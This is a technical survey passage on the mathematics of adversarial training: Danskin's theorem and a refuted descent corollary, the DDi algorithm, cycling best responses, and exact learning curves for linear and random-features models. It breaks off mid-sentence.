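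Mądry and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the theorem. In their corollary, $-g_{\bar\delta}$ is a descent direction for $M$ for any worst-case perturbation $\bar\delta$, as long as $g_{\bar\delta}$ is nonzero. This would justify the training loop even when several perturbations tie for the worst case, since PGD would only have to find one of them.

Their proof applies the theorem in the direction $h=+g_{\bar\delta}$. The maximum over all the ties is at least the value at $\bar\delta$ itself, so the worst-case loss rises along the gradient at a rate of at least $\|g_{\bar\delta}\|^2$. That is correct, but it doesn't follow that the loss falls in the opposite direction. There the theorem gives

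$$M'(\theta;-g_{\bar\delta})=-\min_{\delta\in\Delta^*(\theta)} g_{\bar\delta}^\top g_\delta,$$

which is negative only if $g_{\bar\delta}$ has a positive inner product with the gradient at every tied maximiser.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refutes the corollary with a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate. Co-author Volkan Cevher (2023) gives a simpler one in his lecture slides, *Mathematics of Data*. Let the loss be $\theta\delta$ with $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, so the worst-case loss is $M(\theta)=|\theta|$. At $\theta=0$ every perturbation gives the same loss. Picking $\delta=1$ gives the gradient $1$, and a step in the direction $-1$ raises $M$. This disproves the corollary, but $\theta=0$ is already the minimum, so a step in either direction would raise $M$.

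With two weights the step can fail even where a better one exists. Take

$$L(\theta,\delta)=\theta_1+2\delta\theta_2+\delta^2,\qquad -1\le\delta\le1.$$

The loss is convex in $\delta$, so only the two ends can be worst, and $M(\theta)=1+\theta_1+2|\theta_2|$. At $\theta=(0,0)$ the ends tie, with weight gradients $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$. The step $-t(1,2)$ lowers the loss at $\delta=1$ by $5t$ and changes the loss at $\delta=-1$ by

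$$-t\,(1,2)^\top(1,-2)=-t(1-4)=3t.$$

So the worst-case loss rises by $3t$, however small $t$ is. The step $-t(1,0)$ lowers both losses by $t$.

The vector $(1,0)$ is the shortest one in the convex hull of the two gradients, which is the line segment between them. In general, if $p$ is the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients at all the worst-case perturbations and is nonzero, the steepest descent direction is $-p$. Each of these gradients satisfies $p^\top g_\delta\ge\|p\|^2$, so a small enough step along $-p$ lowers every tied loss. If $p$ is zero, no direction lowers the worst-case loss to first order. This happens in the one-weight example, where the gradients fill the interval from $-1$ to $1$.

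### Why the failure may do little harm

In the two-weight example, the bad step leads to $\theta=(-t,-2t)$, where $\delta=-1$ is the only worst-case perturbation. The next step, $-t(1,-2)$, takes the weights to $(-2t,0)$, where $M=1-2t$. Two steps along $-t(1,0)$ would have reached the same point. Training with one maximiser therefore zigzags around the tie, but in this example, after every second step, it has made the same progress as training along $-t(1,0)$.

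A similar argument holds whenever the loss is convex in the weights for each perturbation. The convex hull of the gradients at the maximisers is then the subdifferential of $M$, the set of slopes of planes that touch its graph from below. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses this version of the theorem for a Gaussian model, after reparametrising the model. The gradient at any single maximiser belongs to the subdifferential, and a short step against it brings the weights closer to a minimiser, even if the step raises the worst-case loss. The loss of a deep network is not convex in the weights, so this argument at most suggests why training works.

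Averaging also helps, because the robust risk changes at the average of the rates on single examples and need not rise when the loss rises on a few of them. If ties have probability zero at the current weights, the robust risk is differentiable there and the usual gradient is exact.

Even if ties are common, their effects can cancel out over a batch. Suppose 100 examples all have the loss in the two-weight example, and PGD starts from a random point, so it is equally likely to reach either end of the interval. The average gradient is then $(1,c)$, where $c$ has standard deviation 0.2. Both losses fall if $c$ is between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, which happens in about 99% of batches. A few examples may dominate the average, however, which would weaken the cancellation. *Clarifying the Behavior and the Difficulty of Adversarial Training* derives, in a simple setting, that adversarial training tends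 to exponentially increase the influence of inputs with large gradients.

### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues turn the correct reading of the theorem into an algorithm, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). A deep network can have infinitely many worst-case perturbations, so DDi works with a finite sample of them. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, describe the procedure as follows:

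1. Run PGD $k$ times on the batch from different starting points, which gives $k$ perturbed copies of it.
2. Compute the average weight gradient on each copy.
3. Find the non-negative coefficients, adding up to one, that make the combination of these $k$ gradients as short as possible.
4. Scale the combination to length one and step against it.

The search in the third step has only $k$ unknowns, however large the network is. Most of the computation goes into running PGD $k$ times for every update. These runs also sample only a tiny fraction of the worst cases, since a batch of 100 examples with two tied perturbations each has $2^{100}$ worst-case versions.

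On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues report that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. The networks in this comparison had smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's values using the other examples in the batch. For networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, PGD training still did better, and they write that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher says in his lecture that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

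Raina and colleagues later tried DDi on text classifiers, where it seemed to work very well. They trained DeBERTa, a language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and attacked it by replacing words. The table shows its accuracy under this attack with and without scaling every gradient to length one.

| Training | Without scaling | With scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.4% | 53.0% |
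| PGD | 26.7% | 64.5% |
| DDi | not listed | 61.1% |

Scaling alone accounts for most of the apparent gain, since even ordinary training reached 53.0% with it and scaled PGD did better than DDi. The scaled models were almost 100% confident in nearly every answer, so the attack had hardly any change in confidence to guide its search. When Raina and colleagues rescaled the class scores to lower the models' confidence, the attack succeeded again and most of the gain disappeared. These experiments cover only text, but they show that higher accuracy after DDi training is not enough to conclude that better descent directions helped.

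### How often ties matter

Cevher argues in his seminar slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, that worst-case perturbations are typically not unique. His evidence is that restarts of PGD end far apart with similar losses, a pattern Mądry and colleagues had also found. But similar losses need not be equal, and without an exact tie the theorem still guarantees that a short enough step lowers the worst-case loss.

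But a near-tie can behave like a tie at practical learning rates. If the two-weight example starts at $\theta=(0,0.01)$, the loss at $\delta=1$ is higher than at $\delta=-1$ by 0.04, so the maximiser is unique. The step $-t(1,2)$ lowers the worst-case loss if $t$ is below about 0.013, but a longer step raises it because the loss at $\delta=-1$ then exceeds the old maximum.

A step fails when the weight gradients at two perturbations with nearly equal loss point in opposing directions. The distance between the perturbations in the ball does not show this either, since two distant perturbations may well have similar weight gradients. Neither set of restart results includes the inner products of these gradients. Mądry and colleagues observed that the training loss on PGD's perturbations fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, which suggests that failures on single examples seldom dominate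 the average. But they measured the loss only at perturbations that PGD found, so it could have risen at others that PGD missed.

### When PGD misses the maximum

Danskin's theorem requires an exact maximiser, which PGD is rarely guaranteed to find. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply to adversarial training, although the method gives good robustness in practice. Liang and colleagues point out that a suboptimal perturbation can even give a zero gradient with respect to the weights, which stops training.

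In the two-unit network from the earlier sections, a training step against the current perturbation can leave the worst-case loss unchanged or even increase it. With the weight $k=8$ on the second unit, PGD from the clean input ends at $x=1$, while the true worst case is $x=-1$, with score $-1$. If $k$ is the only trainable weight, its gradient at $x=1$ is zero, so the step changes nothing. If $k$ is instead fixed and the score has an added trainable term $\theta x$, starting from $\theta=0$, the step at $x=1$ increases $\theta$. This raises the score at $x=1$ but lowers it at $x=-1$ to $-1-\theta$, so the true worst-case loss increases, even though the worst-case perturbation is unique.

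Mądry and colleagues answer this objection by applying the theorem only to a part of the ball where PGD's local maximum is also the global one. The step then lowers the worst-case loss within that region, but in the example it also made the network more vulnerable to perturbations outside it.

They also acknowledge that ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere, but argue that training will never encounter the exceptional points because they have measure zero. This would be convincing for inputs drawn at random, but maximising the loss can lead to exactly these points. For the usual losses, any strict maximum of a ReLU network's loss in the interior of the perturbation ball lies where the network's linear regions meet. At such a point, the output of some unit is not differentiable with respect to its weights or its input.

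A higher loss also does not always mean a classification error. Cevher compares two perturbed versions of an image of a dog. In the first, the network assigns probability 0.49 to the dog and 0.51 to a cat, so it misclassifies the image with a cross-entropy of about 0.71. In the second, it assigns 0.26 to the dog and at most 0.25 to each of three other classes, so it classifies the image correctly, but with a higher cross-entropy of 1.35. Exactly maximising the cross-entropy would select the second image, and training on it would not directly correct the mistake on the first.

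### Full best responses can cycle

Even if each step lowers the loss on the current perturbations, the weights may never converge. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies this for a linear classifier under L-infinity attacks. It models training as a zero-sum game between an adversary, who chooses a perturbation for each input, and a defender, who chooses the weights. The defender minimises the average hinge loss plus a penalty on the squared length of the weights.

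Feature $j$ has mean $\mu_j$ in the positive class and $-\mu_j$ in the negative class, and the features are independent given the label. Their distributions are otherwise largely arbitrary. A feature is non-robust if $\epsilon\ge|\mu_j|$, because the adversary can then move its mean to zero or past it. In each round, the adversary applies the worst-case perturbation $-\epsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ against the defender's latest weights, and the defender then fits the perturbed data completely.

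A single non-robust feature can make training cycle. Let the feature equal $0.1y$ exactly, with $\epsilon=0.25$ and the penalty $w^2/2$. If $w$ is positive, the perturbation changes the feature to $-0.15y$, and the defender's best response is $w=-0.15$. The adversary reverses the perturbation when the weight is negative, so the feature becomes $0.35y$ and the best response is $w=0.35$. The weight then alternates between these two values forever.

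Balcan and colleagues prove that this reversal is general. If the weight of a non-robust feature is positive in one round, it is zero or negative in the next, and vice versa. The weight vector therefore changes each round by at least the length of its part on non-robust features. To show that this part need not vanish, they combine one robust feature, which equals the label with a fixed probability, with many weakly informative non-robust ones. If there are enough non-robust features and the penalty is large enough, the defender keeps relying on them and the weights never converge.

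The game nevertheless has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. The adversary shifts the mean of every non-robust feature to zero and uses the full $\epsilon$ on the robust ones. The non-robust features are then useless to the defender, so it gives them zero weight, and perturbing them no longer changes the loss. Balcan and colleagues prove that the defender's weights are the same in every equilibrium, although the adversary's choice need not be unique.

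In the one-feature example, the equilibrium is $w=0$ with a shift of $0.1$ towards zero. At $w=0$ all perturbations give the same loss, and the equilibrium perturbation is the one that makes the weight gradient zero. This zero gradient is also the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients. Alternating best responses cannot stay at this equilibrium because the adversary always uses the full shift instead of the partial one.

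The proof assumes that the defender fits each perturbed dataset completely, but the usual training loop takes only one gradient step. In the example, with a learning rate of 0.01, the weight moves down by about 0.0015 when it is just above zero and up by about 0.0035 when it is just below. It keeps crossing zero but stays within 0.0035 of it, so the large cycle disappears.

Balcan and colleagues also train on the closed form, replacing the inner maximisation with the dual-norm formula, and prove that this gives zero weight to every non-robust feature. In a synthetic experiment with 10,000 training examples, the weights under alternating training kept fluctuating, and the resulting model classified all clean data correctly but none of it robustly. Training on the closed form was more stable and gave a robust model. If both methods recomputed the perturbation before every gradient step, they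 would take identical steps wherever no weight is zero, so the difference presumably comes from how long the defender trains on each set of frozen perturbations.

### An adversary that moves gradually

Tengyuan Liang (2022), in *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts*, analyses a game in which the learner's model stays fixed while the adversary moves the inputs by repeated gradient ascent on the expected loss. The learner then learns from the moved inputs. No norm ball limits how far the inputs can move, so the analysis concerns the direction in which they move. Their labels follow the true model at the new location, whereas adversarial training keeps the old labels. Statisticians call such a change of inputs under a fixed labelling rule a covariate shift.

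In linear regression, let $w_\star$ be the true weights and $\Delta=w-w_\star$ the model's error. Apart from noise, the expected squared loss at $x$ is $(\Delta^\top x)^2$, and an ascent step of size $\alpha$ is

$$x\leftarrow x+2\alpha(\Delta^\top x)\,\Delta.$$

Each step multiplies the component of $x$ along $\Delta$ by $1+2\alpha\|\Delta\|^2$ and leaves the other components unchanged. With $\Delta=(1,0)$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the input $(1,1)$ moves to $(2,1)$ and then to $(4,1)$. The inputs converge exponentially fast to the direction in which the model is wrong, where new labels are most informative. Liang calls this a blessing because the attack produces the best experimental design for the learner's next round.

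In classification, he finds that the inputs converge at a slower, subquadratic rate to the design that is hardest to learn from. For example, with logistic labels, true weights $w_\star=(1,0)$ and $w=(1,1)$, ascent increases the size of the second coordinate roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the first grows only logarithmically. The direction of the inputs therefore approaches $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$, perpendicular to the true weights. A learner who fits these inputs finds out little about the first weight, the only one that affects the labels.

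These directions depend heavily on the labels. If the adversary in the regression example had to keep each input's original label, as in adversarial training, every gradient step would move the input along $w$ instead of $\Delta$, whether or not the model was wrong along $w$.

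## Exact learning curves for adversarially trained linear models

In the game that Balcan and colleagues analysed, a linear classifier had the same feedback loop between weights and perturbations as a deep network. An exact description can still exist despite this loop. For linear models under L2 perturbations, several papers predict the final result of training, and one predicts the whole course of training, with an error that shrinks as the dimension grows.

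The learning curves can be computed exactly because the worst-case perturbation enters the loss only through $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, by the dual-norm formula. In addition, if the inputs are Gaussian, the score $w^\top x$ is also Gaussian and is fully described by its mean and variance.

### Two numbers in place of a distribution

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, study inputs with $d$ independent standard Gaussian coordinates and labels $y=w_\star^\top x+\text{noise}$, where the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. The residual of any weights $w$ is then Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2=\sigma^2+\|w-w_\star\|_2^2$. The worst L2 perturbation adds $\epsilon\|w\|_2$ to the absolute residual, whose mean is $cs$ with $c=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. The robust risk is therefore

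$$S(w)=s^2+2c\,\epsilon\,s\,\|w\|_2+\epsilon^2\|w\|_2^2.$$

The adversarial distribution is $d$-dimensional, but it affects the risk only through $s$ and $\|w\|_2$. Under L-infinity perturbations, the formula would need the L1 norm of the weights, which also depends on how evenly the weight is spread over the coordinates.

Javanmard and colleagues first suppose that the data are unlimited and minimise $\kappa s^2+S(w)$, where $\kappa\ge0$ sets the importance of the clean risk $s^2$. The solution is $w=w_\star/(1+\rho)$, with

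$$\rho=\frac{\epsilon^2+c\,\epsilon A}{1+\kappa+c\,\epsilon/A},\qquad A=\frac{1}{\|w_\star\|_2}\sqrt{(1+\rho)^2\sigma^2+\rho^2\|w_\star\|_2^2}.$$

The unknown $\rho$ measures how much training shrinks the true weights, and equals the ridge regression penalty that would give the same answer. The unknown $A$ is the ratio $s/\|w\|_2$, the typical residual relative to the length of the weights. Increasing either unknown increases the other, so one has to solve the two equations together. The table gives solutions for $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\|w_\star\|_2=\sigma$, with the risks as multiples of $\sigma^2$.

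| Objective | Fraction of $w_\star$ kept | Clean risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean risk only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Both, equally weighted ($\kappa=1$) | 0.74 | 1.07 | 1.81 |
| Robust risk only ($\kappa=0$) | 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

Varying $\kappa$ traces a trade-off curve between clean and robust risk that no linear model can beat, even with unlimited data and computation. In this example, the first 7% increase in clean risk brings more than four fifths of the possible reduction in robust risk.

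### Limited data

With limited data, the trained weights depend on the particular sample. In the proportional regime, where the number of examples $n$ and the dimension $d$ grow together, the individual weights remain random, but Javanmard and colleagues prove that $s$ and $\|w\|_2$ converge to fixed values, which they can compute from an optimisation problem in five scalars.

The proof replaces the inner maximisation with its closed form, then rewrites the training problem as a min-max problem that is linear in the $n\times d$ matrix of inputs. The Convex Gaussian Minimax Theorem lets the proof replace this random matrix with two random vectors, and averaging over them leaves a problem in the five scalars. One is the error of the trained weights, $\|w-w_\star\|_2$, up to scaling. The other four come from the reformulation, and together with this error they give $\|w\|_2$. The scalar problem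 is convex in the variables it minimises and concave in those it maximises, so a short gradient computation solves it. In simulations with $d=1000$, its predictions were close to the results of gradient descent.

As $n/d$ grows, the risks of adversarially trained models approach the trade-off curve for unlimited data. With fewer examples than dimensions, a small or moderate $\epsilon$ also lowers the clean risk. Ordinary least squares has a clean risk of about $\sigma^2 n/(n-d)$ when $n>d$, which is $2\sigma^2$ at $n/d=2$ and $11\sigma^2$ at $n/d=1.1$. Adversarial training shrinks the weights, which helps when much of the risk comes from fitting noise. At $n/d=10$ this helps little, and the clean risk soon rises with $\epsilon$.

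The peak in the clean risk near $n=d$ is part of a pattern called double descent, in which the risk rises as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples and falls again once it exceeds that number. Javanmard and colleagues find the same pattern in adversarial training, but the peak moves towards more parameters per example as $\epsilon$ increases.

### Classification

For two Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$, the robust error of given weights (with no intercept) is

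$$\Phi\left(-\frac{w^\top\mu-\epsilon\|w\|_*}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $w=(3,-4)$, $\mu=(1.5,-2)$, $\Sigma=I$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the error is 0.6% on clean inputs, 2.3% under L2 attack and 3.6% under L-infinity attack. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) gives exact clean and robust accuracies for adversarially trained classifiers on such mixtures. The analysis allows a general covariance and attacks in any $L_p$ norm with $p\ge1$, and it accounts for the way the effect of adversarial training varies with the attack, the amount of data and the size of the model.

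In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) consider a single Gaussian population whose labels come from a noisy linear rule. The attack is bounded in a weighted L2 norm, so perturbations can be larger in some directions than in others, and training may use a different weighting from the attacker's. They prove that a system of eight equations determines the clean and robust errors in the proportional regime.

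Only two combinations of the unknowns matter in the end. One is the correlation $r$ between the model's score and the noisy true score. The other is $h$, the largest shift the attack can cause in the model's score, in units of that score's standard deviation. The clean error is $\arccos(r)/\pi$. The robust error adds the inputs that the model classifies correctly but too close to the boundary:

$$2\int_0^{h}\Phi\left(\frac{r\nu}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)\frac{e^{-\nu^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,d\nu.$$

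For $r=0.8$ and $h=0.5$, the clean error is 20.5% and the attack adds another 24.0%.

The model of the data divides the input coordinates into blocks, each with its own variance, importance for the label and exposure to attack. With a single block, $h$ is the same for all weights, so only the direction of the weights matters. Tanner and colleagues find that every version of adversarial training then performs equally well once data are plentiful, because every version finds the true direction. With several blocks, training can lower $h$ by relying more on the blocks that are harder to attack. Protecting some directions in this way reduces accuracy, while others can be protected without any loss. Protecting all directions uniformly is an effective defence.

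According to Tanner and colleagues, Taheri and colleagues (2023) had already analyzed ordinary L2 attacks, allowing for correlated Gaussian inputs and comparing adversarial training with the best achievable error. Vilucchio and colleagues study consistent attacks, which leave the true score unchanged. They derive exact limits of the errors after adversarial training on Gaussian data, with attacks in a general $L_q$ norm. They also analyze a model whose inputs are transformed versions of hidden factors. In that model, adding features can help or harm, depending on the measure of robustness and the regime.

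Their formula for fixed weights shows how much a small misalignment matters in high dimension. For Gaussian inputs of length about 1, and weights that have correlation $m$ with the truth but are otherwise random, a consistent L2 attack exists with probability

$$2\Phi\big(\epsilon\sqrt{d(1-m^2)}\big)-1.$$

With $m=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is 11% for $d=100$ and 84% for $d=10{,}000$.

### The direction of gradient descent on separable data

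All these formulas describe the minimiser of a training objective, but on some data the objective has no minimiser. If a linear classifier can separate the training examples, lengthening the weights in a separating direction always reduces the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is now the margin, so gradient descent lengthens them forever. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, ask which direction the weights take.

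Let $\gamma$ be the largest possible distance between a separating boundary through the origin and its nearest example, and let $u$ be the unit weight vector of that boundary. If $\epsilon>\gamma$, some allowed perturbation makes the data inseparable, and the robust loss has a unique finite minimiser. If $\epsilon<\gamma$, every perturbed example still has a margin of at least $\gamma-\epsilon$ along $u$, so every gradient step has a positive component along $u$. Li and colleagues prove that under L2 perturbations the direction of the weights converges to $u$, as in ordinary training. The length of the weight vector grows without limit, while its components perpendicular to $u$ stay bounded.

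The adversarial distribution then converges even though the weights do not, because it depends only on their direction. In the limit, it consists of the two classes, each shifted by $\epsilon$ towards the other along $u$.

Adversarial training can reach the direction $u$ faster than ordinary training. When the weights point nearly along $u$, the loss on the examples closest to the boundary is about $e^{-(\gamma-\epsilon)\|w\|_2}$. The nearer $\epsilon$ is to $\gamma$, the longer the weights must grow to reach a given loss. In one of the paper's experiments, with four points in the plane, $\gamma=1$ and $\epsilon=0.95$, the weights must grow 20 times as long as in ordinary training. Longer weights point more nearly along $u$ because their components perpendicular to $u$ stay bounded.

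Li and colleagues prove that the error in direction after $T$ steps is of order $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $1/\log T$ for ordinary training. But this rate requires choosing $\epsilon$ in advance so that $\gamma-\epsilon$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$, which means knowing the margin and the number of steps. For a fixed $\epsilon$, their bounds on the length give only the $1/\log T$ rate of ordinary training, with a better constant.

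With other norms, the perturbation also changes the destination. The weights converge to the direction that maximises

$$\min_i\; y_i w^\top x_i-\epsilon\|w\|_*\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|w\|_2=1.$$

As $\epsilon$ approaches the largest margin measured in the attack's own norm, this direction approaches the one that achieves that margin.

### The inner maximisation as a single number

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, follows the weights through every stage of training. The setting is a single-index model, in which the loss $f$ depends on the input only through the score $w^\top x$. Inputs come from a mixture of two Gaussian classes, and labels are either the class itself or a function of a true score $w_\star^\top x$ and noise. As in Ribeiro and colleagues' theorem, a perturbation can shift the score by any amount up to $\epsilon\|w\|_2$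 in either direction. Hence

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} f\big(w^\top(x+\delta)\big)=\max_{-1\le s\le1} f\big(w^\top x+\epsilon s\|w\|_2\big),$$

where $s$ is now a number between $-1$ and $1$ and no longer the residual's standard deviation. A problem in $d$ dimensions has become a search over one number. With a convex loss one of the two ends is worst, so $s$ is minus the label in classification with a decreasing loss, and the sign of the prediction minus the label in least squares.

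Training is one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example once. With learning rate $\eta$ and no weight decay, step $k$ is

$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\frac{\eta}{d}\,f'\big(w_k^\top x+\epsilon s_k\|w_k\|_2\big)\left(x+\epsilon s_k\frac{w_k}{\|w_k\|_2}\right).$$

The last bracket is the perturbed input, so this is the usual adversarial training step, with the exact worst-case perturbation and a batch size of one.

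### Differential equations for the statistics

Each step changes the weights by a small random amount, and over $d$ steps most of the randomness cancels. Sabelli therefore measures time as $t=k/d$ and derives ordinary differential equations for quantities such as the robust risk and the length of the weights. Over any fixed span of time, the actual values differ from the solutions by at most a constant times $d^{-a}$, for any $a<1/2$, with probability that approaches one rapidly as $d$ grows.

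The equations are easiest to read for least squares with a single class centred at zero and loss $f$ equal to half the squared residual. Write $s^2$ again for the mean squared residual on clean inputs and $A=s/\|w\|_2$. If $K$ is the covariance of the inputs, the gradient of the robust risk is

$$\left(1+\frac{c\epsilon}{A}\right)\big[K(w-w_\star)+\rho\,w\big],\qquad \rho=\frac{\epsilon^2+c\epsilon A}{1+c\epsilon/A}.$$

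This is the gradient of ridge regression with penalty $\rho$, multiplied by a factor that rescales the learning rate. The expression for $\rho$ is the one Javanmard and colleagues found for the minimiser, with $\kappa=0$. $A$ changes during training, so the effective penalty and learning rate $\eta_{\mathrm{eff}}=\eta(1+c\epsilon/A)$ change too. The penalty is large when the fit is poor relative to the length of the weights. As the fit improves, the penalty falls and the effective learning rate rises.

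Let $v_j$ be the variance of the inputs along the $j$-th eigenvector of $K$, and let $w_{\star j}$ be the component of the true weights in that direction. For each direction, the equations track $a_j$, the squared component of the current weights, and $b_j$, the product of that component with $w_{\star j}$:

$$\frac{da_j}{dt}=-2\eta_{\mathrm{eff}}\big[(v_j+\rho)a_j-v_jb_j\big]+\frac{\eta^2}{d}v_jS,$$

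$$\frac{db_j}{dt}=-\eta_{\mathrm{eff}}\big[(v_j+\rho)b_j-v_jw_{\star j}^2\big].$$

The bracketed terms pull the weights towards a shrunken version of the true weights $w_\star$. The last term of the first equation is the noise from using one example at a time, and it is proportional to the robust risk $S$. Summing over directions closes the system, because the sums $\|w\|_2^2=\sum_ja_j$ and $s^2=\sigma^2+\sum_jv_j(a_j-2b_j+w_{\star j}^2)$ determine $A$, $\rho$, $\eta_{\mathrm{eff}}$ and $S$. If all the variances are equal, summing the equations themselves leaves only two, one for the squared length of the weights and one for their inner product with $w_\star$. With two classes, the system also includes the weights' inner products with the class means.

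### No constant learning rate is safe near the optimum

In ordinary least squares without label noise, every residual is zero at the true weights, so the steps shrink as training approaches them. Any constant learning rate below $2d/\mathrm{Tr}(K)$ then brings the weights steadily closer. Sabelli shows that no constant learning rate does this in adversarial least squares. The perturbed residuals are not zero at the best robust weights, so each step still moves the weights by a random amount. Close enough to the optimum, this random movement outweighs the average movement towards it.

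Suppose that all variances are 1, the labels have no noise, $\|w_\star\|_2=1$ and $\epsilon=0.5$. The best robust weights are then $w_\star$. If the current weights differ from $w_\star$ by 0.1 in a perpendicular direction, a step brings them closer only if $\eta$ is below about 0.31. At a distance of 0.01, the limit is about 0.03. In ordinary least squares, the limit would be 2 at both distances.

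The learning rate that reduces the distance fastest is half this limit, but computing it requires knowing the optimum. Sabelli compares this rate with exact line search, which chooses the learning rate that lowers the robust risk most at the next step. The two rates can differ greatly when the input variances are very unequal. If most of the remaining error lies in low-variance directions, exact line search takes steps that are too short. A large effective penalty reduces this difference.

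### The ridge limit

If $A$ converges during training with a constant learning rate, so does the effective penalty, and Sabelli shows that the weights tend to the ridge solution

$$w_\infty=(K+\rho_\infty I)^{-1}Kw_\star.$$

The trained model keeps almost all of the true weight in directions with variance well above $\rho_\infty$ and loses most of it in directions with variance well below $\rho_\infty$. The convergence of $A$ is an assumption. Sabelli proves that $A$ stays between two positive constants, and simulations suggest that it converges.

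For very small learning rates, equal variances of 1 and labels without noise, the limiting penalty has a formula. Up to $\epsilon=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ the penalty is zero and training recovers $w_\star$. From $\epsilon=\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$ the weights go to zero. In between,

$$\rho_\infty=\frac{\epsilon^2-c\,\epsilon}{1-c\,\epsilon},$$

so training keeps 75% of the true weights at $\epsilon=0.9$, 50% at $\epsilon=1$ and 27% at $\epsilon=1.1$. Ribeiro and colleagues' single training example had an abrupt switch at $\epsilon=1$, which this population spreads over an interval.

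At larger learning rates, the ridge solution still describes the average weights but underestimates their risk. The fluctuation in any one direction vanishes as $d$ grows, but the fluctuations in all $d$ directions together add to the risk. With $\epsilon=1$, $\|w_\star\|_2=1$ and $\eta=0.2$, the equations still settle at $\rho_\infty=1$, so the average weights are $w_\star/2$, but the mean squared residual is 0.278, compared with 0.25 for the ridge solution.

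The same numbers describe the adversarial distribution late in training. Each input moves by $\epsilon$ along or against the unit weight vector, which has a cosine of 0.95 with the true weights. The equations do not predict the rest of the vector, which differs from run to run, but with equal variances it has no effect on the risk.

### Which assumptions a deep network breaks

Some of Sabelli's assumptions mainly keep the equations manageable. The inputs come from two classes whose covariance matrices commute, so the matrices share eigenvectors and the system separates along those directions. Real image classes need not have commuting covariance matrices, so this assumption is restrictive even for a linear model.

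The theorem requires nonzero weights, because the perturbation has no definite direction when they are zero, and it applies only until training reaches a point where the robust risk is not differentiable. Ties between worst-case perturbations don't matter in least squares with noisy labels, because a fresh example has a residual of exactly zero with probability zero, but training a deep network can create them. The theorem also assumes one-pass training, so it doesn't cover the usual practice of training on the same images for many epochs, which makes the weights depend on examples that will be used again.

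The restriction to L2 matters because standard adversarial training on images uses L-infinity. Under L-infinity, the loss depends on the L1 norm of the weights, which cannot be computed from the squared components summed over each eigenspace. Li and colleagues' result on the direction of the weights covers L-infinity, but it describes only the end of training on separable data, not the path the weights take.

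A deep network violates the single-index assumption more completely than any of the others. Under that assumption, every input has the same worst direction, up to sign, so the perturbation reduces to one number. In a deep network that direction varies with the input, and the scores are generally not Gaussian even when the inputs are. When Li and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 2s from 9s, they had to replace the exact perturbation with 20 steps of PGD. Adversarial training still reduced the loss on clean training digits faster than ordinary training, especially in the narrower networks, but their theorem does not explain why.

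## Two-layer networks, with fixed features and with learned ones

Several theorems describe adversarial training of nonlinear models, mostly networks with one hidden layer. Each relies on an assumption that keeps the worst-case perturbation simple enough to follow. Some assume that the hidden weights are fixed at random values or move only slightly. Others allow the network to learn its features but assume data in which an attack has only a few useful directions.

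### Random features

In a random-features model, the hidden weights are random and never change, and training adjusts only the output weights $\theta$. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, study a model with $N$ hidden units and the prediction

$$f(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{N}\theta_l\,\sigma(w_l^\top x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\max(z,0)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

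Each $w_l$ has length one, and the constant gives every unit an average output of zero. The inputs have $d$ independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The labels are $y=\beta^\top x$ plus noise of variance $\tau^2$, with $\|\beta\|_2=1$. The attack is an L2 attack on the squared residual.

The dual-norm formula would fail if a perturbation could switch many units on or off, but in high dimension it can't. Suppose $N=d$ and $\epsilon=1$. The squares of the changes in the $N$ weighted sums then add up to at most about 4, however large $N$ is. At most 400 units can therefore move by more than 0.1, out of perhaps a million, and only about 8% of units start within 0.1 of their kinks. With a threshold that shrinks slowly as $d$ grows, the share of units that switch goes to zero. Hassani and Javanmard prove that

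$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}|y-f(x+\delta)| \approx |y-f(x)|+\epsilon\,\|g(x)\|_2,$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the prediction at the clean input. The worst-case perturbation is thus nearly a single step of length $\epsilon$ along or against this gradient. The error is of order $\log(d)/d^{1/6}$, which is still about 2 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the theorem promises little at that size. In simulations with $d=100$, though, the theory's predictions were very close to the results of gradient descent.

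The direction of $g(x)$ varies from input to input. If the output weights are random, for example, the gradients at two independent inputs have a cosine of about 0.5, whereas in a linear model it would be 1. But the length of $g(x)$ is nearly the same for almost all inputs. Its square is close to

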